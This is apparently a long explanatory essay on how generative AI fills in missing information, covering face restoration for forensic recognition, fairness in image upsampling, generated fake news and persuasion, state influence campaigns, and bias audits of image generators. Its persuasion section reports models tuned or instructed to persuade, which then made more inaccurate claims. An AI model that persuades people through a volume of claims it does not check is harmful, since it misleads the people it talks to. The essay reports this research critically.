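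Blurred faces retain some information about the missing detail, so the evidence on sharpening is more mixed. Restoration cannot add facts about the person, but it may make the surviving information easier for recognition software to use. In *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition*, Ugail, Alawar and colleagues (2025) damaged clean photographs with blur, noise and compression, then restored them with a version of Flux adapted to faces. Restoration raised recognition accuracy from 29.1% to 84.5%.

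They acknowledge that real footage usually suffers from several kinds of damage at once. The experiment reportedly covered 3,000 people, yet every success rate listed by type of damage is a multiple of 1/21, such as 4.8%, 9.5% and 85.7%. That would be very unlikely with 3,000 people, which suggests that the breakdown is based on a much smaller sample. The gain may be real, but someone should repeat the test before investigators rely on it.

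Norman and Farid (2025) found in *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* that restoration can make facial recognition less accurate. They tested older kinds of restoration tool on line-ups in which software had to pick the right person from six pictures. One tool that turns faces to the front reduced a leading program's accuracy from 89.7% to 80.4%, and another reduced it to 43.4%. Combining the first tool with a face sharpener moved the right person up the ranking in 9,749 of 30,535 line-ups. But when they applied that combination to line-ups that the software had already got right, 60% of them failed. Unlike the researchers, a detective would not know the correct answers and so could not tell which pictures to leave alone.

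In its guidance, NIST (2026), the US standards institute, accepts that searching with an enhanced picture may put the right person on a list of candidates, but warns that the search may also return a false match.

Additional photographs of the same person are more useful, because each adds information that rules out some of the faces that fitted before. *Collaborative Feature Aggregation for Face Super-Resolution and Robust Re-Identification* (2026) compares several methods on badly degraded faces about 32 pixels across. One single-image method produced fine detail but did not preserve the person's identity or gender. The paper's own method combined several images and recovered both better, though this comparison was by eye.

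### PULSE and the likeliest answer

The best-known example of bias in image sharpening dates from 2020, when a program called PULSE turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. PULSE uses an image generator trained on faces. As Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues explain in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (2024), it searches the faces the generator can make for one that, when shrunk, matches the blurred picture.

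Many people blamed unrepresentative training data. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, agree that the data are skewed, but they show that the choice of method can widen the skew. Their example uses cats and dogs. Suppose that 80% of the animals in the prior are dogs, and that the pictures are so blurred that even the most cat-like one is at most twice as probable for a cat as for a dog. Bayes' rule then gives

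P(dog | y) = 0.8 · p(y | dog) / [0.8 · p(y | dog) + 0.2 · p(y | cat)]

Dividing the top and bottom by p(y | dog), and putting in the largest allowed ratio of 2, gives the lowest value this can take:

P(dog | y) ≥ 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3

A dog is therefore the more likely answer for every picture, including the pictures of cats. A program that always chooses the most likely answer never produces a cat, even though the prior gives cats a 20% probability. Researchers call this bias amplification, meaning that the outputs are more skewed than the training data. A cat would become the more likely answer only if the evidence favoured it by more than 4 to 1.

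PULSE behaved in much the same way in an experiment, although it does not calculate these probabilities. Jalal and colleagues trained a generator on 80% dogs and 20% cats, shrank new pictures of 500 dogs and 125 cats to 8 × 8 pixels, and had PULSE restore them. It turned 101 of the cats (about 80%) into dogs, but only 10 of the dogs (2%) into cats. That left 34 cats among the 625 restored animals, about 5% instead of 20%. With a generator trained on 80% cats, PULSE turned 123 of 125 dogs into cats and one of 500 cats into a dog.

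The researchers compared PULSE with posterior sampling, which draws an answer at random in proportion to its probability given the blurred picture. With the mostly-dog generator, posterior sampling got 70 cats and 59 dogs wrong. Cats made up 114 of the 625 outputs, or 18%, close to their true share.

A more extreme test shrank each picture to a single pixel, which contains almost no information about the species. A program guessing from the prior alone should turn about 80% of the 125 cats into dogs and 20% of the 500 dogs into cats, or about 100 errors of each kind. Posterior sampling turned 102 cats into dogs and 106 dogs into cats.

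### What would count as a fair reconstruction

Some errors are unavoidable when the picture has lost so much, so Jalal and colleagues ask how a fair method would distribute them. Let x* be the true picture, x̂ the reconstruction and c any group of people. One option is to demand equal error rates, which they call representation demographic parity:

P(x̂ ∈ c | x* ∈ c) is the same for every group c

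Another is proportional representation. It requires each group's share of the outputs to match its share of the people photographed:

P(x̂ ∈ c) = P(x* ∈ c)

A method could meet this overall while treating particular pictures badly. Conditional proportional representation therefore applies the same requirement separately to every blurred picture y:

P(x̂ ∈ c | y) = P(x* ∈ c | y)

If 30% of the people whose photos could have produced a particular blurred image belong to a group, 30% of the reconstructions from that image must show members of that group.

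Posterior sampling meets this last criterion by construction. It draws x̂ from the distribution of x* given y, so the two probabilities are equal for any group, and the program needs no list of groups. Jalal and colleagues prove that no other method can do this for every possible grouping, because two distributions that agree on every set are identical.

Whether error rates are equal depends on how people are divided into groups, and people disagree about the division. Suppose a program reconstructs 70% of white, South Asian and East Asian faces within the correct group, and turns another 10% of South Asian faces into East Asian ones and vice versa. The three groups have equal error rates. But if all Asian people are counted as one group, those mix-ups are no longer errors, and the success rate for Asian faces rises to 80% while the rate for white faces stays at 70%. Jalal and colleagues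 prove that only perfect reconstruction gives equal error rates for every grouping.

Proportional representation also produces a higher error rate for minorities. With two groups, the shares stay correct only if as many cats become dogs as dogs become cats. Since there are four times as many dogs, each cat is four times as likely to be changed. In the experiment, posterior sampling got 56% of cats and 12% of dogs wrong. Jalal and colleagues acknowledge this, and show that sampling from a reweighted prior can equalise the rates for one division into groups, but someone has to choose that division.

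The guarantee also assumes that the model's prior matches the people whose pictures it restores. In the experiment with cats and dogs, the researchers made the test set match the training data. The guarantee does not apply to a service whose users differ from the people in its training data.

Laszkiewicz and colleagues tested five methods on human faces, training them on either a balanced collection or one that copied the racial make-up of common datasets. None produced statistically fair and diverse results with either collection, though the balanced one helped most of them. DDRM, a diffusion method, came closest to fairness after balanced training and was furthest from it after skewed training. The results of Jalal and colleagues' sampler changed little between the two.

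### Why a fair draw cannot identify anyone

Fairness between groups says very little about whether a picture shows the right individual. A random draw is in fact less likely to be correct than the most probable answer. In the example with cats and dogs, when the posterior is 2/3 dog and 1/3 cat, answering "dog" is right two times in three. A random draw is right only when it happens to agree with the truth:

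(2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9

If 1,000 people fit a blurred picture equally well, a model that generates one of their faces has a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing the right person, and a wrong face looks just as sharp as the right one.

Random draws also let people choose the result they want. Jalal and colleagues count it as a benefit that unhappy users can run the program again until the result represents them. That is reasonable for someone restoring a family portrait who knows what the person looked like, but an investigator could keep drawing until the face resembled their suspect. Jalal and colleagues also suggest looking at many draws together, which is safer because it shows how much the possible faces differ.

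### AI-enhanced evidence in court

The leading American ruling on AI-enhanced video is *State v. Puloka*, which a Washington State trial court decided in March 2024 and Resch describes in detail. The defence in a triple-killing case wanted to show jurors a bystander's ten-second iPhone video that a filmmaker had enhanced with Topaz Video AI. The filmmaker did not know what the program had been trained on or whether it used generative AI. An analyst for the prosecution testified that the program had multiplied the number of pixels by about 16, adding some information and removing some that the camera had recorded.

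On those figures, the software computed about 15 of every 16 pixels in the enhanced video. Ordinary enlargement also fills in pixels, but it uses formulas that an analyst can repeat and check, whereas the defence could not explain how Topaz chose its details.

The judge excluded the video. Washington courts require a new technique to be generally accepted in the relevant scientific community, which the judge decided was forensic video analysts rather than film-makers. The judge also found that the enhanced version represented "what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown" and risked confusing the jury. Jurors saw the original recording instead and convicted the defendant.

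Resch knew of no published US decision that had approved generatively enhanced video as trial evidence. But the ruling does not bind other courts, and it depended partly on how little the defence could say about its software, so a party with proper validation tests might do better.

Someone who offers an enhanced video in court may have to prove that the method is reliable, but someone who claims that an original recording is fake needs, in effect, evidence about that recording. Brown (2026) reports in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* that the Iowa Supreme Court upheld a conviction for sexual abuse that rested partly on a video, in *State v. Amyda* (2026). The victim had recognised her bedroom, her clothing and a tattoo on the defendant's hand. The defence pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had altered this recording.

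Rules about trial evidence offer less protection during an investigation, when police may use an image to decide whom to question or arrest. A researcher quoted by the University of Colorado Boulder (2025) warns that people tend to trust a match once AI has processed the picture, even if the original was poor. The university also cites a newspaper investigation that found at least eight wrongful arrests after facial-recognition matches, but does not say whether anyone had enhanced the pictures.

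## Fabricated text and its effect on readers

Conditional sampling can fabricate text as well as pictures. A user can ask a language model for a news article, a leaked letter or a hundred social media comments, and the model samples words that fit the request. The text usually does harm only if people read and believe it. Experiments show that generated text can change people's opinions, but researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory.

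### How a condition steers the words

A language model writes one word, or fragment of a word, at a time. It gives every possible next word a probability based on the text so far, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A prompt is the simplest condition. It comes at the start of the text, so every later word depends on it, and the model needs no separate guidance term. The model's prior supplies whatever the prompt leaves open, including names, figures, quotations and any stereotypes.

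Developers can also train a model with control fields, which are labelled slots for details such as an article's outlet or date. The user fills in some slots and the model writes the rest.

A further option leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts its probabilities as it writes. *FUDGE* (2021) trains a classifier to read an unfinished text and predict whether the finished one will have some attribute a, such as a negative tone. At each step the program multiplies the two sets of probabilities, then rescales them so that they add up to 1:

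p(next word | text so far, a) ∝ p(next word | text so far) · p(a | text so far, next word)

This is Bayes' rule again, with the language model as the prior and the classifier in the role of guidance. Suppose a sentence begins "Shares in the company", and the model gives "rose" a probability of 0.6 and "fell" 0.4. The classifier rates the chance of a negative text at 0.2 after "rose" and 0.8 after "fell". Then

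rose: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12
fell: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32
p(fell | negative) = 0.32 / (0.12 + 0.32) ≈ 0.73

"Fell" is now the likelier word, although the model alone preferred "rose". What the shares actually did plays no part in the calculation.

The classifier has to score unfinished text, much as image guidance has to score a noisy image, and averaging over every possible continuation is generally intractable. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) estimates that average with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model of word sequences. *GeDi* (2020) instead builds its classifier from a language model trained with opposing labels, such as positive and negative. It compares how probable each next word is under the two labels, which also cancels out patterns common to both. For example, if both sets of training texts were film reviews, the word "film" would be likely under either label, so the comparison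 would not make it more probable.

### Grover, a fake-news generator from 2019

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) describes Grover, a model built to find out what a propagandist could do with control fields. Grover treats an article as five fields: the outlet's web address, the date, the authors, the headline and the body. The researchers trained it on 120 gigabytes of news and split the fields at random during training, so that it learned to generate any of them from the others. In one demonstration, they specified an outlet, a date and a headline linking vaccines to autism. Grover generated the article, then an author's name, and then a more realistic headline to replace the original.

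The researchers gave Grover the details of articles from known propaganda sites and had it write new versions. Three paid raters scored each of 100 originals and 100 new versions on whether it read as if it came from a trustworthy source. The originals averaged 2.19 out of 3, and the new versions averaged 2.42. These scores mostly reflect style, and the study did not measure whether the raters believed the claims. Grover's ordinary news articles scored below those written by journalists.

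Grover was also the best detector of its own text. In a test with equal numbers of human-written and generated articles, it classified 92% correctly. The best rival program's accuracy was 73% according to the paper's abstract, but 70% according to the detailed results.

Its advantage probably comes from the way it picks words. Grover was set to choose only from the most probable words that together held 96% of the probability, which keeps a model from drifting into nonsense. Human writers sometimes use a word from the remaining 4%. If each word had an independent 4% chance of being one of these, a 500-word human article would contain none with probability

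0.96⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 700 million

A detector that shares the generator's view of which words are improbable can notice that they are missing.

The 92% figure also depended on having 5,000 examples from the same generator. With a few hundred or fewer, accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing, although adding articles from a smaller version of Grover raised it to about 78%. On a platform where generated articles are rare, even a detector with 92% accuracy could flag more human-written articles than generated ones. If 100 of 10,000 articles were generated and the detector erred equally often on both kinds, it would correctly flag 92 generated articles and wrongly flag 792 human-written ones.

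### What general chatbots changed

Training the largest Grover model cost about $25,000, and its users had to fill in fields. With a general chatbot, a user can specify the outlet, slant and tone in an ordinary sentence, then ask for revisions. The chatbot can also hold a conversation, a threat that Zellers and colleagues mentioned but did not study.

Chatbots also brought some obstacles for propagandists, because a company that runs one can train it to refuse requests and can monitor accounts for abuse. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT would not help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The user had also asked for help editing status reports on other covert operations, which gave OpenAI evidence of a much larger effort. Someone who runs an open-weight model on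 their own computer leaves no record of their requests with a company.

### How far generated text changes opinions

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein et al., 2024) reports an early survey experiment with 8,221 Americans, using real foreign propaganda articles and versions written by GPT-3, a language model from 2020. About 24% of people who read no article agreed with the propaganda's main claim, compared with 47% of those who read the original and 44% of those who read a generated version. By this measure, GPT-3's articles were already nearly as persuasive as professional propaganda.

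Chatting with a language model persuades people more than reading a message from it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated a political statement on a scale of 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a set position, and rated the statement again. Compared with having no persuasive conversation, reading a 200-word message from a model moved opinion by about 7 points, and chatting with the same model moved it by about 10. These are points on a scale, so they cannot be compared directly with Goldstein and colleagues' percentages.

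Tailoring an AI's arguments to each person added less than half a point to their persuasive effect on average, though many people fear this kind of persuasion. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked better, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told simply to be as persuasive as possible.

Training models to persuade also increased their effect on readers, especially for open-weight models. The researchers trained a scoring program to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, had the language model write at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest score. This is conditional sampling where the condition is that the reader changes their mind. The method raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. The scoring program was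 an adapted GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations, so a propagandist could not get the same result from the small model alone.

Greater persuasiveness often came with more errors. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. An AI program did most of the fact-checking, and its ratings correlated closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

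When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told one model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive, which suggests that falsehoods don't persuade better than facts. It is more likely that the number of claims persuades readers, and that a model under pressure to produce more claims gets more of them wrong.

Later experiments with newer models support this explanation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched several leading models against human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The persuaders included world-champion debaters, who chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers compared each shift in opinion with the shift after a chat about a non-political topic.

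| Persuader | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing errors. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

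AI also persuaded people to donate money. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity.

These effects mostly faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. A lasting shift of nearly 2 points from a single conversation is still considerable, but the typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes and the participants were paid to take part.

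### Influence campaigns outside the laboratory

Real propagandists have to find their own readers. OpenAI rates the campaigns it catches on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (the campaign stays within one community or platform) to 6 (it triggers a policy response or other concrete action, such as violence). Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that none of the first five campaigns scored above 2.

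Many later campaigns did no better. Two from China, which criticised American data centres and tariffs, scored 1 and 2, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI found that most of the posts it identified in the tariff campaign drew little or no reaction. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described accounts that promoted a supposed institute of experts based in Israel. Some of the listed experts had died before the institute existed. OpenAI judged the campaign's impact limited, SC Media UK reports.

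OpenAI disclosed a Russian campaign and an Iranian one on 8 October 2026. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Russian campaign scored 5 and the Iranian one 4, and that they were the first OpenAI had rated as high-impact.

The Russian group ran a research centre in Latin America, where it hired local people who apparently did not know whom they worked for. These employees wrote most of the centre's material. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. In one fake recording, for example, a supposed water company employee said the Bolivian government was about to declare a state of emergency and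 cut off water to La Paz, which the government denied.

The Iranian group invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to real publications. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. The group used ChatGPT to polish the articles, write the pitches to editors and produce batches of social media comments, which received few likes, views or replies. One of the outlets had a potential audience of nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but the articles often drew little reaction.

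In both campaigns, false stories reached more people through established media than through fake accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The Russian accounts mostly used the chatbot to write reports for their superiors. OpenAI concluded that the two operations closely resembled complex operations from before generative AI, though AI made some of the work easier.

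Ratings like these show how far a claim travelled, and an official denial shows that a government took it seriously, but neither shows that anyone changed their mind. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but says it is still unclear whether these campaigns influence public opinion.

Company reports are also selective, because they cover only the operations that a company detected on its own service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that its cases are the most notable and novel, not typical misuse. A campaign that used an open-weight model and escaped notice would not appear in any of these reports.

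### Does cheaper fabrication matter?

Sceptics argue that producing falsehoods was never the main obstacle to spreading them. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, point out that the internet already holds far more misinformation than people read. Demand for it is limited and concentrated in a particular group of readers, so producing more adds little. More polished fakes may also have little effect, since crude ones already satisfy those readers.

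*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examines real cases, most of them from that year's elections around the world. Half involved no intent to deceive. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that someone could have made content similar to the deceptive ones cheaply without AI, for example by using ordinary editing software or giving a genuine video a false caption.

A rough calculation shows why reach matters so much. Suppose a campaign persuades one voter in a hundred to have a conversation as effective as those in the 2026 experiments. Average opinion across all voters would then move by

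0.01 × 12.9 ≈ 0.13 points

on the day, and by about 0.02 points if the effect faded as it did in the follow-up. Doubling the number of people reached would do as much as doubling the persuasiveness of each conversation, and reach varies far more. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues make the same point about mass persuasion, although their own results are among the strongest evidence that AI persuades.

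The campaigns of 2026 mostly fit the sceptics' account. Almost nobody read the easily produced comments, while the successful operations reached people through real publications or hired real people. But the Iranian case shows that the way text is produced can affect its distribution, since editors accepted the articles partly because they looked professional. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a researcher who said the text read as authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. The ease of producing variations may also help a falsehood get past moderators. Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen argues that a propagandist can keep altering a post slightly until some versions get through.

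The argument is weaker for people who already have an audience, such as political candidates. Before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports these figures and describes several of the advertisements, including an AI-generated one in which Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughs at cards that celebrate the 9/11 attacks and wish death on America.

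The project says its 2026 total is almost certainly too low, because AI is hard to detect. The total does not separate deceptive advertisements from harmless ones or measure any effect on votes. Spending averaged more than $600,000 per advertisement, and most of it presumably paid for showing the advertisements, which supports the sceptics' view that distribution is the expensive part. But a campaign with that budget can now fill its airtime with realistic scenes of events that never happened.

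Breaking news is another difficult case for the sceptics. After the Minneapolis shooting in January, many people wanted to see the masked agent's face and no real picture was available. The demand existed before the fake pictures did, as the sceptics would expect, but someone without editing skills could not have made one so quickly without AI.

Chatbots could also change how political claims reach people, because voters now ask them questions. In a survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, one in five respondents planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and about two in five had already received election details from an AI search summary. Only 1% considered AI their most credible source. Allies of both parties have started studying how to influence the answers. One left-wing group launched a service that tracks chatbots' answers about candidates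 and recommends ways to change them, and a conservative group published research on which sources chatbots cite most.

So far, chatbots seem more likely to correct the best-known election falsehoods than to spread them. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, asked popular chatbots about claims such as rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. Ahmed, who worked on the study, reports that the chatbots consistently disputed these claims. But most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had generated themselves, so a voter who asked one to check a suspicious clip could easily get the wrong answer.

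Election officials had less help catching such material than before. Three weeks before the vote, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* that cooperation between the federal government, the states and technology companies had weakened.

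## How skew in training data reaches the output

An image generator prompted for "a photo of an engineer" produces a person of a particular apparent gender, race and age, although the prompt mentions none of these. The model fills them in from its prior, which it learned largely from captioned pictures on the web. Skew can come from the pictures, their captions, the program that interprets the prompt, or later tuning.

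### From web pictures to the model

LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to find the people in it and label the apparent gender and race of almost 200 million of them. About 42% were labeled as men and 35% as women, and the rest had no clear gender label. About 28% were labeled as White, roughly four times the share labeled as Black, the next-largest group. More than half had no clear race label.

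Captions also associate some groups with crime more than others. The researchers collected images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words. Compared with their share of the whole collection, men appeared in these images 57% more often, Black people 51% more often, and people labelled Middle Eastern about three times as often. White people appeared 22% less often. A model trained on these images and captions can learn to associate the overrepresented groups with crime, even though the person described may be a victim or a lawyer.

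Early versions of Stable Diffusion read prompts with the text half of CLIP, the network that compares pictures with sentences. CLIP represents both as lists of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two lists shows how closely they match. This gives a measure of how strongly a word c leans towards one gender:

d(c) = [average cos(women's pictures, c) − average cos(men's pictures, c)] / standard deviation

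A positive value means CLIP places the word closer to pictures of women. *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness* used a related test and found that CLIP links men with science, engineering and careers, and women with arts, caregiving and family. The differences were around 0.6 standard deviations, and reached 1.57 in a comparison of white men with Black women.

Girrbach and colleagues tested how well the training data predict these associations, using more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they compared the share of women in the matching LAION images with the share in pictures from two early versions of Stable Diffusion. A straight-line fit on the LAION share explained about 64% of the variation between words in the Stable Diffusion share.

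The 64% figure measures how well the data predict which words lean more female than others, not how much of the bias the data cause. A model that halved the share of women for every word would fit a straight line perfectly while adding a large skew of its own. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired these words with people who were not white.

Tuning can also add skew. Developers often tune generators with reward models, which score how good an image looks or how well it fits the prompt. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, started with images of people from different groups and adjusted the generator's starting noise to raise the score, using prompts that did not mention race. With two of the reward models, more than 80% of the images that originally showed Black people were then labelled white by a classifier. The experiment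 changed only the noise, not the generator, so it shows the direction of the bias but not how much these scores have shifted the output of any commercial product.

### How an audit works

An auditor writes a prompt that leaves out the attribute of interest, generates many images from different random starting points, labels the people in them, and compares the shares with a baseline. The number of images matters. If the true share of women is 50%, a sample of 100 images has a 95% margin of error of

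1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.098

or about 10 percentage points either way.

Two audits from 2023 set the pattern for later work. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) recounts that Bianchi and colleagues found historical stereotypes in how DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion depicted occupations. The other audit, by Luccioni and colleagues, covered 150 occupations and found that white people and men dominated the images.

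Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) later extended audits to everyday life in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They wrote 3,217 gender-neutral prompts about activities, places, objects and jobs, and generated 200 images for each prompt with each of five open-weight models. They kept about 2.3 million images after removing those without a recognisable person and those that showed both men and women.

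Women appeared in 88% of the images of baby care and 83% of those of shopping, but in only 8% of those of car maintenance. Nursing jobs were shown as 96% female and construction jobs as 1%. Prompts that paired a person with an object produced much less skewed results, most often around 40% women. Audits that cover only occupations therefore probably overstate the skew in everyday use.

Commercial models can have very different defaults. In January 2026, Balestri tested OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image with four prompts that most people would consider interchangeable, generating 400 images per prompt with each model (*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, 2026).

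| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

Software labelled about 96% of the people generated by the two models as white. If Google's training images resemble LAION, which contains more men than women, they alone cannot explain why 94% of the people Gemini generated were women. Tuning or hidden instructions in the product may be responsible, but outsiders cannot determine which by testing it.

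*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 systems, including newer generators from both companies, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. The main prompts stated a race or nationality, a sex and a job, but never mentioned looks. Human raters found the generated faces more attractive than photographs of real people for all 23 systems with enough rated images. On both of the main automated measures, every system's white faces scored higher than its Black faces.

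### Errors in the labels

Most audits label thousands of faces with software that has its own biases. Alvero and colleagues checked for this by running the same programs on real photographs. Their main program scored white faces 0.23 standard deviations above Black faces in photographs, but 0.61 above them in generated images. A constant bias in the software therefore cannot explain the whole gap in generated images.

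Other checks are weaker. Gupta and Brown used a program called DeepFace to label 8,100 images, but one of them reviewed only 50 by hand and agreed with the program on 48. They also turned off the requirement that DeepFace find a face before labelling an image, so some labels may describe pictures without a clear face. Errors on this scale could hardly explain their main result, that 76% of the people were men, but they could easily affect a comparison between two similar models.

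Race is harder to label than gender because even people disagree about it. In the LAION study, agreement between two human annotators on race was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their average agreement with the software was 0.64.

Nearly all audits use only two genders. When Girrbach and colleagues tried adding "nonbinary" as an option in their audit of everyday prompts, their labelling program assigned it to 332 of 5.7 million detected people. Either the generators rarely depict people who look non-binary or the program rarely uses the label, and in both cases appearance does not establish anyone's gender.

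Counting faces also misses other differences. *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion* shows that changing only the gender word in a prompt can alter objects elsewhere in the image. In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) compared standard bias measures with users' ratings of images from five models and found that the two only partly agreed.

### Three baselines that give different answers

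The same set of images can look fair or unfair depending on what it is compared with. Comparing the images with the training data shows whether the model adds skew. Comparing them with workforce statistics shows whether they match the people who do a job today. A third standard is equal shares for each group, but someone has to choose and defend that goal because data cannot show that it is the right one.

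*Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* compares 100 images per job from each of three generators with real US hospital leaders. The table gives the percentage who were men.

| Position | Real hospitals | DALL-E | Midjourney | Imagen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 73.2 | 100 | 96 | 68 |
| Chief financial officer | 65.2 | 100 | 84 | 42 |
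| Chief medical officer | 85.7 | 100 | 91 | 53 |
| Chief nursing officer | 9.4 | 46 | 7 | 38 |

Midjourney's images of chief nursing officers are close to the real gender split, which is far from equal. DALL-E's are close to an equal split, with about five times as many men as the real figures. Across all four jobs, 50.3% of the people in Imagen's images were men. Measured against real hospitals, that nearly even average combines too few men among finance and medical chiefs with too many among nursing chiefs.

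The choice of baseline also affects whether models seem to be improving. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown compared four generations of Stable Diffusion across 20 occupations. On average, the gender split was 28.9 points away from equal in version 1.5 and 29.1 points away in version 3 Medium, so it did not improve by that standard. But the average shortfall of women relative to the US workforce fell from 27.1 points to 20.4.

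Workforce figures can be ambiguous. Gupta and Brown's baseline for "cleaner" is 46% women, an average of janitors (29%) and housekeepers (89%), and it is unclear which of the two jobs a generator should depict. US figures may also be a poor standard for users in other countries.

Girrbach and colleagues compared the gender balance in their generated images with US workforce data for 365 occupations. Among occupations where most workers were men, the male majority was larger in the images for 79 to 88% of them, depending on the model. Among those where most workers were women, the female majority was larger for 41 to 63%. The researchers call this bias amplification, but the comparison does not show that the models added to the skew in their training data, because web pictures may already be more skewed than the workforce.

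### Why a faithful model can appear to amplify bias

Comparing outputs with the training data has a trap of its own. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion and measured amplification as

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in training images whose captions name the occupation. A positive value means that the outputs are further from an equal split than the data. With this method, the model seemed to amplify bias by 12.57 points on average. For engineers, women fell from 25% of the training images to 10% of the generated ones, and *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) still uses these two figures to illustrate amplification.

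The result is puzzling because training pushes a model to match its data. PULSE amplified skew by searching for one good match, whereas Stable Diffusion draws its outputs at random. Seshadri and colleagues found that much of the gap came from how the captions were worded.

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 pictures of engineers, of whom 300 are women. People tend to mention gender when they find it unusual, so the captions state it for 200 of the women but only 20 of the men.

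| Caption | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the gender | 200 | 20 | 91% |
| Does not state it | 100 | 680 | 13% |
| All captions | 300 | 700 | 30% |

The prompt "engineer" resembles the captions that do not state a gender. A model that copied its data perfectly would therefore produce 13% women, and the formula would give

A = |13 − 50| − |30 − 50| = 17 points

even though the model had added no skew at all. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The odds of a woman start at 300 to 700, but a caption without a gender word is only about a third as likely for a woman as for a man:

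(300 / 700) × [(100 / 300) / (680 / 700)] = 100 / 680

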